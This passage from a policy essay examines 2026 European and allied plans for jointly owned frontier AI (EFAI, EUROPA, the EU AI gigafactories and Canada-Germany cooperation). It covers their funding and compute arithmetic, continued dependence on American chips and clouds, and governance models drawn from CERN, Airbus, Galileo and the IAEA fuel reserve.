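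The politics also differ. Most of the American software industry opposed the encryption controls, but in 2026 it was divided over open weights, and the leading closed developers had a commercial interest in restrictions. Even the encryption controls lasted most of a decade before they collapsed. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country shut out of frontier models for only months or years would suffer real harm.

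## Plans for jointly owned frontier AI

A country that relies on open-weight models still needs others to train the next one. Few countries could afford to train a frontier model alone, so several governments now want to train one together. Some of their plans are older than the US order of June 2026, but the order made them easier to justify to taxpayers.

### What governments have agreed so far

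The newest plan is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), launched in Paris on 2 December. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists its founders as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, working with the European Commission. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion, including €800 million from private partners over five years. The founding partners include the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, part of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Some of the partners' contribution is computing time and engineering help, so the laboratory will receive less than €800 million in cash from them. The seven governments are also considering adding 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years.

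These governments plan to form a European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal body through which EU members can run a joint project. The consortium would own the laboratory, a non-profit European company that would hire researchers and choose their projects. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says the aim is frontier models that reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. But the founders mostly discuss models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science, which would not replace the model that summarises patients' records in Lyon. They have not decided whether outsiders may reuse the laboratory's models. Work should start in the second quarter of 2027.

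EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, is building something closer to what the hospital needs. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that the Commission chose EUROPA to develop an open model that works in all 24 official EU languages and has more than 400 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many. The Commission announced its choice a week after the June order, but had opened the competition in February. *Sovereign Compute*, on the blog aicentral, reports that the prize is up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputing programme, for one year, and warns that Europe has no fallback if the only winner fails.

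The largest sums are for "AI gigafactories", big data centres for training and running models. The Commission invited bids for up to seven of them on 30 July. Income Magazine's *Pentru a rămâne în cursa inteligenței artificiale, Uniunea Europeană lansează o licitație* gives the EU's contribution as €500 million for each of four sites and €1 billion for each of three larger ones:

4 × €0.5 billion + 3 × €1 billion = €5 billion

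Eighteen member states would contribute about the same again, and the Commission hopes for €20 billion from private investors. The smaller sites would each have the equivalent of at least 75,000 advanced processors and the larger ones 100,000. Governments would support the sites mainly by buying computing time. France, for example, has promised to order €100 million worth for its public services, including hospitals. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". The public would therefore help pay for the gigafactories without necessarily controlling them.

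Construction of the EU's AI gigafactories has not begun. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that governments had committed only about €1 billion. The rest of the EU's share depends on its 2028–2034 budget, which member states have not agreed on, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Industry sources in the same article doubt that many European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. Bids were due on 12 November, but member states asked for more time to arrange funding and contracts. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) gives 4 February 2027 as the new deadline for the smaller sites and reports that Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, called the delay very regrettable. The deadline for the larger sites has since moved to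 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

Nineteen EU countries are backing a separate industrial AI programme worth more than €10 billion (Krempl, 2026, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*).

The Canada-Germany Sovereign Technology Alliance is much less developed. The two countries' digital ministers announced it in Munich on 14 February 2026, when they also signed a declaration on AI covering compute, research and training for skilled workers. Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Le Canada et l'Allemagne signent une déclaration d'intention commune* (2026) describes the alliance as a platform for practical cooperation among trusted partners. The alliance appears to have no budget, compute or legal body of its own. An earlier agreement included work on large language models, according to Innovation,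 Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025). The two countries have not announced a joint government model.

Companies have moved faster. In April, the Canadian developer Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announced they would combine, with about €500 million in financing from the Schwarz group, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reports that Canada's government said in October it was taking a stake in Cohere. Canada also joined EuroHPC that month, so its researchers and businesses can apply for time on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* puts EuroHPC's budget at €8.2 billion and its membership at 39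 states. EuroHPC is older and less ambitious than the other plans, but it already has machines and rules for sharing them.

### What the money would buy

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts Oracle as well and expects more than $700 billion, much of it for AI. At Brookings' exchange rate, €1 billion is about $1.17 billion, and the whole gigafactory programme is worth about $35 billion. Measured against the four companies' spending:

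EFAI's first phase: 1.17 ÷ 725 × 8,760 hours ≈ 14 hours

All seven gigafactories: 35 ÷ 725 × 365 days ≈ 18 days

The gap in electrical power is smaller. EFAI's 100 million GPU-hours a year would take about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. The table converts chips into megawatts using Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a 100,000-chip cluster.

| Project | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI's public computing time | 11,400 | 15–21 MW |
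| One of the larger gigafactories | 100,000 | 130–180 MW |
| All seven gigafactories | 600,000 | 780–1,080 MW |
| Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in September 2026 | | 946 MW |

The seven gigafactories together would therefore draw about as much power as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already does, by Epoch AI's estimate. Brookings does not expect the first to open until about mid-2028.

A coalition would not need to spend as much as the four companies, because they are competing with one another and much of their capacity serves customers around the world. To match them, the EU would have to spend about €620 billion a year, far more than its members spent on defence in 2025.

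The cost of a single training run is a fairer comparison. Suppose EFAI used a full year of its GPU time on one model, with chips like Nvidia's H100 running at 40% of their top speed:

100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

This is about seven times the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into the largest Chinese model released by October 2026. EFAI could therefore train a substantial model if its members linked enough of their machines. But one run of that size would leave no computing time for the experiments researchers need to do beforehand, or for the laboratory's other projects.

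Staying close to the frontier would be harder than reaching it once. Training costs for leading models are growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, a budget that could pay for a frontier model in 2026 would cover between a quarter and a twelfth of one in 2028. A coalition that always spent a tenth as much as the leaders would match their spending of roughly two to three years earlier. Its models would probably lag by less than that, because latecomers can copy published methods and avoid others' mistakes, as Moonshot did with K3.

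An emergency reserve would be much cheaper. At Woodward and Rogoyski's prices, 10,000 chips would cost $300–500 million and could run about 150 copies of K3, each on 64 chips. Hospitals and ministries could switch to these copies during a cut-off. None of the current plans includes such a reserve. France's order of computing time for its public services comes closest, but a hospital would also need a promise of priority when others wanted the same chips.

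### How much capability to aim for

Some European leaders want Europe to compete at the frontier. In 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, compared the planned gigafactories to "a CERN for AI" that would let Europeans develop the most advanced models (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative*, 2025). President Macron said at the Paris summit in December that Europe could win the race (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026).

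The best reason to build a jointly owned frontier model is cyber defence, where last year's model may not be good enough. A national cyber agency cannot count on buying or downloading the best model, because the United States has restricted foreign access and China has proposed doing the same. A coalition with its own frontier model would also have something to offer the United States in return for access to American models. But the coalition would have to keep up with the frontier year after year, and current budgets would not pay for that.

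Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) assumes that such countries cannot lead at the frontier and offers them four strategies:

| Strategy | What the country does | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes indispensable in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, with ASML | The technology changes, or a foreign company buys the national champion |
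| Align | Commits to one superpower in return for access | United Arab Emirates | The superpower's priorities change |
| Share | Pools money, rules and bargaining power with other countries | European Union | Members disagree, and still rely on American clouds |
| Hedge | Buys from several countries and builds its own systems where independence matters most | Japan | It needs a lot of expertise and may annoy every supplier |

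The June order made alignment look riskier than it had when Chatham House published these strategies four months earlier. Washington refused Britain an exemption, even though Britain was about as closely aligned with the United States as a country could be. Chatham House does advise aligned countries to get access guarantees in writing and to keep the option of leaving. Hedging worked better in June for users who already had accounts with several providers.

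Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share the work that needs scale, such as large training runs, data centres and testing, while each country controls how it uses the results. For example, the coalition might train a general medical model, and France would adapt it to French patients' records and decide which hospitals could use it. This division makes sense because adapting a model costs far less than training one, and countries disagree more about how to use a model than about how to train it.

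Brookings would have the coalition concentrate on AI for robots, power grids, railways, hospitals and other physical systems, where American companies are less established. China is already strong in this area and installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The coalition should therefore compete for customers who care more about who controls a system than about its price.

Brookings estimates that even this narrower programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years. Existing European and national funds could provide tens of billions. Brookings proposes using public purchasing to help close the gap. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services. If they committed 1% of that to the coalition's products, suppliers would have €20 billion a year in orders, twice the public money for the whole gigafactory programme. But much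 of the €2 trillion pays for things like roads and medicines, so a ministry would have to buy less of something else or show that the new systems save money.

In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) favour "coordinated specialisation", in which each country contributes what it already does well. They compared seven economies on eleven layers of AI production and seven kinds of governance power, and found that the economies' strengths rarely overlapped. The EU, for instance, led on five of the seven governance measures but ranked near the bottom on nine of the eleven production layers. In their proposed coalition, rules and chipmaking machines would come from the EU, chip factories from Taiwan, memory chips from South Korea, experience with data rules from Japan, and public digital systems from India.

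Under García-Herrero and Dutta's plan, the members would share enough compute to keep critical services running during a cut-off while they negotiated its end. García-Herrero and Dutta do not claim that this would make the members independent. The aim is realistic, but the members would still need a model to run on the shared chips, and American export rules cover many of the chips that Taiwan makes. The plan also does not explain why a country that had built enough compute for itself would keep sharing it.

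### Whether the spending deepens dependence

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, published a series arguing that spending on AI sovereignty can strengthen the suppliers it is meant to replace. *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) uses the example of Lovable, a Swedish company worth $6.6 billion whose customers build websites and apps by chatting with an AI. Lovable sends their requests to models from Anthropic and Google, so these American suppliers earn more when Lovable grows. They can also copy its product. Images posted online in April appeared to show Anthropic working on a similar app builder.

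The second part of *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) discusses DeepL, a German company that trains its own translation models, and the pull of American cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Europas KI-Souveränität*.

The joint projects also depend on American suppliers. AMD is a founding partner of EFAI. Japan's Noetra, the industrial AI project that Brookings would build its coalition around, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories. Fakti.bg reports that public money would pay only for the gigafactories' AI chips, not for their buildings, electricity or staff. If so, much of the €10 billion from European taxpayers could go to American chip companies.

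Brookings accepts that members would still depend on American chips but wants to limit the harm any one supplier could do. Members could stockpile chips, buy from several designers and keep open-weight models as a fallback. A cutoff would affect applications sooner than data centres. If Washington ordered Anthropic and Google to stop serving Lovable, Lovable would lose their models at once, but a gigafactory could run for years on the chips it already had. The AI Now argument is therefore more convincing about applications than about data centres, although paying for either can enrich American companies.

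Kaltheuner, in *What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like*, wants governments to decide where they can compete before they spend. She does not say that Europe should stop building. Governments could also set a practical test, such as funding only projects that could run for two years without new chips, licences or software from any one foreign country. This would address the concern in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) that companies selling "sovereign" products may define the word to suit themselves.

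The US government may also object to an independent coalition. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which says that countries in Pax Silica cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft does not name China and could also apply to a coalition of European and Asian countries. Reuters could not establish whether officials would send the letter. Countries that plan to fill joint data centres with American chips should find out whether the US would object before they sign contracts.

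### Who hosts, who votes and who can switch it off

If ten countries jointly owned a model that ran in Finland, Finnish police could enter the data centre and Finnish officials could cut its power in an emergency. Unless the agreement covered these powers, the other nine countries would depend on Finland instead of on the United States. García-Herrero and Dutta therefore want governments to settle the rules before building anything.

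CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has dealt with this problem well. Twelve European states founded it in 1954. Richer members pay more, but each member has one vote on the council. Switzerland and France host the laboratory under agreements that stop their officials from entering without its consent. It still depends on local electricity, and in 2022 it shut down its accelerators two weeks early because of Europe's energy crisis. Physicists could wait for the accelerators to restart, but a hospital that relied on a jointly owned AI model might not be able to wait for service to return. CERN also does no military work and publishes its results, so its members seldom argue over who may use those results. Members would argue much more over access to a model like Mythos 5, which is valuable to defenders partly because attackers do not have it.

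Airbus is a better model for making a product. French and German companies formed the consortium in 1970, Spanish and British ones joined later, and each country built different parts of the aircraft. Governments provided long-term funding and airlines placed orders, but Airbus did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project with little capital and no single organisation responsible for delivering a product. EFAI would at least have a company responsible for its research, although it has no customers yet.

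Airbus also shows the limits of joint ownership. Its first airliner used American engines, and its aircraft still contain many American parts. Iran Air ordered about 100 Airbus planes in 2016 but had received only three when the United States revoked the export licences in 2018. A jointly owned data centre with American chips could face similar restrictions on whom it serves.

The closest precedent in purpose is Galileo, the satellite navigation system Europeans built because they distrusted American control of GPS. Governments wanted it under civilian control and expected private investors to pay much of the cost, but the partnership with industry collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers took over the funding. The system began service in 2016, about eight years late, and had cost around €10 billion by 2020. The gigafactories also rely on private investors, who are expected to provide two-thirds of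 the funding.

Galileo has been useful without replacing GPS, because most phones can use both. When Galileo failed for nearly a week in July 2019, phones relied on GPS and other satellite systems. A jointly owned model could provide the same kind of backup, but it would fall behind within a year or two and need replacing, whereas a satellite can stay useful for more than a decade.

When Galileo threatens the EU's security, member states decide unanimously what to do, and the EU's foreign-policy chief can give provisional instructions if there is no time to wait. A jointly owned model would need a similar rule, because a safety problem might require a shutdown within hours. One official could be allowed to pause the model, and the pause could lapse after a few days unless a large majority of members confirmed it. With seven members and a two-thirds rule, five votes would be enough, so no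 single member, including the host, could block confirmation.

Scarce capacity is harder to divide. Brookings proposes giving members access in proportion to their contributions, which encourages them to pay. But a country that paid 2% of the cost of a 10,000-chip reserve would get 200 chips, enough for three groups running K3. That might serve its hospitals on a normal day but not during a cut-off, when every ministry would want to use the chips too. Members could first guarantee each country enough capacity for its critical services and then divide the rest by contribution. Britain's experience with Galileo suggests that they should also agree on what happens when a member leaves. Britain helped pay for and build the system but lost access to its secure government service after Brexit.

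One advantage of AI over accelerators and satellites is that every member can keep a full copy. If all ten countries held the model's weights, Finland could refuse to run the model but could not take it away from the others. Each country would still need chips, and they would have to cooperate to train the next version. But ten copies are harder to protect from theft than one, and the members could no longer be sure that an order to stop using a dangerous model would work everywhere. Members could reasonably keep an ordinary language model in every country but restrict a model that specialises in finding software flaws to two well-guarded sites.

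EFAI's current design spreads the hosting risk more simply. Its members would offer time on their own public machines, so if one host withdrew, only part of the compute would be lost. But Libnanews notes that the founders have not said which sites will provide that time or how much each country will contribute.

### An agency that would supervise frontier AI

BetaKit reports that Canada's government has floated a "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, to regulate AI models internationally. The board would not own any frontier models. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, says that the G7 or G20 could set it up and that Canada and the EU share an interest in protecting critical infrastructure. Virkkunen agrees that the risks are global while the EU's rules are not.

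The Financial Stability Board cannot give orders to banks or governments. Its members agree on standards and apply them through their own laws. An AI board that worked this way could help countries use the same tests, share incident reports and ask providers one set of questions, which would have been useful after the Medicare breach. But the board would depend on the United States and China for information about their companies, and neither has much reason to let other countries write binding rules for its most valuable technology.

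A supervisory board also would not keep a model available to a country that had lost access. For nuclear energy, the International Atomic Energy Agency addresses this problem with a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, from which an eligible country can buy if political events interrupt its normal supply. An agency could run a similar reserve for AI, with an open-weight model and enough chips for emergency use. This would cost far less than trying to build frontier models, and the reserve could admit countries such as Kenya that no current coalition has invited.
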